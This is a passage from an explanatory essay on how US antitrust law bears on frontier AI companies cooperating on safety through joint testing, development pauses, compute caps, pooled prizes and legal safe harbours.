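The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. It covers safety controls but not speed, so a company could presumably comply without slowing down. An agreement with the White House protects companies from antitrust law only if it rests on a statute that provides such protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had fixed prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not used the formal procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

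### Joint safety research

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead writes that AI companies could work together by testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging methods for keeping AI systems under control, or sharing computing power for safety work. Much of this seems to fit the American joint-venture statute, which covers experiments and exchanges of research information. Felstead thinks most of it would probably survive a lawsuit anyway.

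The statute's rule-of-reason protection applies to companies that are making or carrying out a contract, so an informal call between two safety teams may fall outside it. The companies also have to keep commercial plans out of their discussions. If one company lends a rival an unreleased model for two weeks of testing, the rival learns what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and could adjust its own launch to match. Having an outside evaluator test the model and share only the safety results would reduce this risk.

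Some forms of cooperation would be illegal despite having a good purpose. Two companies could not agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they needed the money for safety research. They also could not agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. Dividing the market might spare them some duplicated work, but it would also end their competition for customers, and courts treat such agreements as illegal per se.

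When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have done this because they feared antitrust scrutiny. They may also have wanted to protect trade secrets, and an antitrust exemption would not remove that concern.

### Pauses after a failed test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for pausing AI development when a test reveals a serious danger. Suppose tests show that one company's new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company stops training and deploying that model and others like it. The other companies receive a warning and pause their own similar models. None of them publishes related research in the meantime. The companies investigate, add safeguards, and resume work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

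Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What binds the companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
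| Mutual auditor | Each company's separate contract with the same auditor, which tells it when to pause | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for a pause the law requires |

The features that would make the pausing agreement work would also help to prove that it exists. Anthropic wants a pause in which laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. It also wants the companies to settle in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Felstead argues that commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help a plaintiff show that competitors had agreed to limit their output. The companies could reduce the legal risk by making their promises vaguer, but each would then have less reason to trust the others.

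A mutual auditor weakens the evidence of an agreement without removing it. Each company signs only with the auditor, but company B still stops work because company A's model failed. A court could find an agreement between A and B despite the separate contracts. The companies would have a better case if the auditor were independent and the tests left it little discretion. Felstead also suggests that the auditor might count as a standards organisation, which the joint-venture statute protects. Even then, the statute would not protect the companies that paused.

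Even in a full inquiry under the rule of reason, the companies would need to show a benefit that the court could recognise. They could argue that a tested model is a better product, or that customers buy more when they trust the industry. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' claim that competition itself endangered the public. Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. The engineers could have made a similar argument about people who drive across a bridge that somebody else paid for. The AI companies would therefore have to persuade the court that the size of the danger makes their case different.

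Voluntary pausing avoids these problems, but many people doubt it would work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Anthropic warns that if one company pauses alone, the main effect is to change which company leads.

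These doubts may be overstated where each company would gain by holding back if the others did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace without a contract, if each expects the other to hold back and can see its progress soon enough. AI companies could get some of the same benefit by publishing their own safety thresholds and letting outside evaluators report their progress. If each company decided for itself whether to continue, a plaintiff would find it much harder to prove an agreement.

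Frontier AI companies would have to be careful about what they said in public. A company that announces "we will stop if you stop" may appear to be making its competitors an offer. The FTC can act against unfair methods of competition even when there is no agreement, and it has brought cases against companies for inviting rivals to collude.

OpenAI's Charter promise to help a rival project that is close to AGI raises a similar issue. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but the other project would presumably have to agree to accept its help. Felstead thinks such an agreement might count as an unlawful limit on output, though that would depend on its terms.

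### A cap on everyone's research

The leading companies could agree to a cap, for example that none of them would use more than a tenth of its computing power to make AI more capable. A cap would apply regardless of test results, whereas a pause can be limited to models that have failed a test. In Gan's model, a common limit on pace reduces the danger far more than pooling half the prize does. But a cap would probably be the hardest of the four designs to defend in court. It would directly restrict the development of new products, much as the carmakers allegedly did with pollution controls, and the joint-venture statute would not cover it.

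Enforcing the cap would create a further problem, because the companies would need to know how much computing power their rivals had and what they were using it for. They could use the same figures to work out when a rival was preparing a launch or how much spare capacity it had to serve new customers. An outside inspector could collect the figures in confidence and report only breaches, but would still be enforcing a limit that competitors had agreed between themselves.

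Felstead proposes amending the statute to allow some limits on output for safety. The companies would have to show that a limit reduced a particular risk, agree on it openly, give it an end date and allow for review. A general cap would not meet these conditions. A cap that followed the discovery of a specific danger, and lapsed after six months unless an independent body found that the danger remained, would come much closer to meeting them. It would also closely resemble one of Alaga and Schuett's pauses.

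### A pooled prize

Suppose instead that three companies agreed to share half of the profits from the first AI able to do all of their research. Each could work as fast as it liked, and none would need to inspect the others' laboratories, so they would exchange much less sensitive information than under a pause or a cap. But the written contract would clearly prove an agreement, and the companies would have chosen its terms to weaken each other's reason to hurry.

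The supermarkets in *Safeway* escaped immediate condemnation partly because their agreement lasted only months and they had competitors outside it. AI companies would find both points harder to make. A pooled prize might have to stay in force for years. The companies could point to competitors in China and to any American developer that had not signed, but each outsider they named as a serious competitor would also be a reason to doubt that the contract would make anyone safer.

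*Citizen Publishing*, the Tucson newspaper case, would be more relevant if the companies shared profits continuously instead of agreeing on a single fixed payment. But a single payment would require them to agree in advance on what counts as winning and how much the prize is worth, and OpenAI and Microsoft's attempt to define AGI suggests how hard that would be.

A company acting alone could reduce its own prize with little antitrust risk, for instance by promising to give away most of any enormous profit. But the pledge that Bova, Müller and Harack suggest takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so it would be an agreement among competitors, though the money would go to charity instead of to each other.

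Such a pledge would leave each company free to set its own prices and pace, so a court might be more lenient, but the pledge's purpose would still be to make winning less rewarding.

The exemptions now under discussion would do little to protect a pooled prize. The Law Reform Institute, for example, has drafted a bill to protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" about risks from frontier models. A payment to the loser of a race is not information, and a court would have to interpret "assistance" very broadly to include it. Felstead's amendment would allow pauses but does not cover payments.

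### Safe harbour or shield for incumbents

People who want a safe harbour, meaning a rule that certain kinds of cooperation are lawful, are mostly worried about legal uncertainty. A company's lawyers may expect to win a case and still advise against cooperating, because the case could last years and end in triple damages. Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation in 2024. Felstead supports a narrow safe harbour but not a general exemption, because the AI industry is already concentrated and companies could use a broad exemption as cover for ordinary collusion.

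Altman's reply to Amodei is closer to the view that existing law is good enough, at least to make a start. The companies have already tested each other's models and exchanged safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which gives this view some support. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. None of this settles whether the law allows the companies to agree to slow down.

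Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity on September 15 because they were asking for more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep out newcomers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

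The race models give some grounds for this suspicion. In the worked example, two firms gain by slowing down together even when the invention endangers nobody. Companies could therefore ask for the same exemption whether they feared a catastrophe or only wanted to save money.

A slowdown alone is a poor moat, however, because newcomers would find it easier to catch up with leaders that had agreed to wait. In the earlier example with three firms, C gained more than either A or B when those two held back. The moat would work better if the government also imposed rules that only large companies could afford to follow, so Ferguson had reason to consider the two requests together.

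The EU's competition chief objected for a different reason, arguing that competition between AI companies reduces risk. Competition usually increases risk in AI race models, but these models leave out the possibility that a safer product attracts customers. The disagreement matters in practice because an American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where the Commission has already fined carmakers for limiting their technical development.

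### Ways to make cooperation lawful

The companies and the government have several options, which differ in who has to act and whom they would bind.

| Option | Who must act | What it could protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter | Justice Department | A specific plan that the department agrees not to challenge | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Notification | The companies | Joint safety research | Does not cover limits on output |
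| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Kinds of cooperation that the agencies consider low-risk | Do not bind courts or private plaintiffs |
| Exemption for sharing information | Congress | Exchanges about specified dangers | Probably does not cover a pause |
| Exemption for pauses | Congress | Temporary limits tied to a specific danger | Companies could misuse it to restrict competition |
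| Voluntary agreement for national defence | The president and the companies | Actions under an approved agreement | Depends on the government's cooperation |
| Duty to slow down | Congress | Whatever the law requires | Lawmakers must decide when development is too dangerous |

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a review letter under existing rules. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it does, or decline to say. If it declines, the companies could be worse off, since they would have drawn attention to their plan without getting any reassurance. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions.

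New guidelines would help more companies at once, but their value would depend on their terms. The old guidelines treated a research collaboration as safe if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. If there were five comparable frontier laboratories, that rule would have covered a collaboration between two of them, but not three. Restoring it would therefore help small research projects but not a slowdown or pause that included all five.

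Neither a letter nor guidelines would have stopped the subscribers' suit, because federal agencies control only the cases they bring themselves and can't take away the right of customers and states to sue. The waiver that Amodei requested probably wouldn't have stopped it either, unless Congress authorised it.

Congress has already removed that risk for one kind of cooperation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats and help each other deal with them without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute modelled its AI bill on this exemption. The bill would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Such a law would suit the exchange of test results and warnings. If one company warned another about a dangerous capability, the second could decide by itself whether to pause.

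The Defense Production Act offers another possibility, which Felstead mentions only briefly. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out those agreements. This might cover some work against AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons without a new law. It would be harder to use for a general slowdown, and an administration that sees the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to try.

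Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A duty would also bind American companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers tentative proposals for domestic regulation that would control when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

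The government has already delayed AI products without any agreement between competitors. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's full release after officials examined its capabilities. These measures affected access to finished models, but a duty to slow down would have to cover research inside the laboratories. Regulators would need to measure dangerous capabilities early enough to act on them, and Congress would have to decide how much delay the public should accept. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was close. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless their own government imposed a similar limit.
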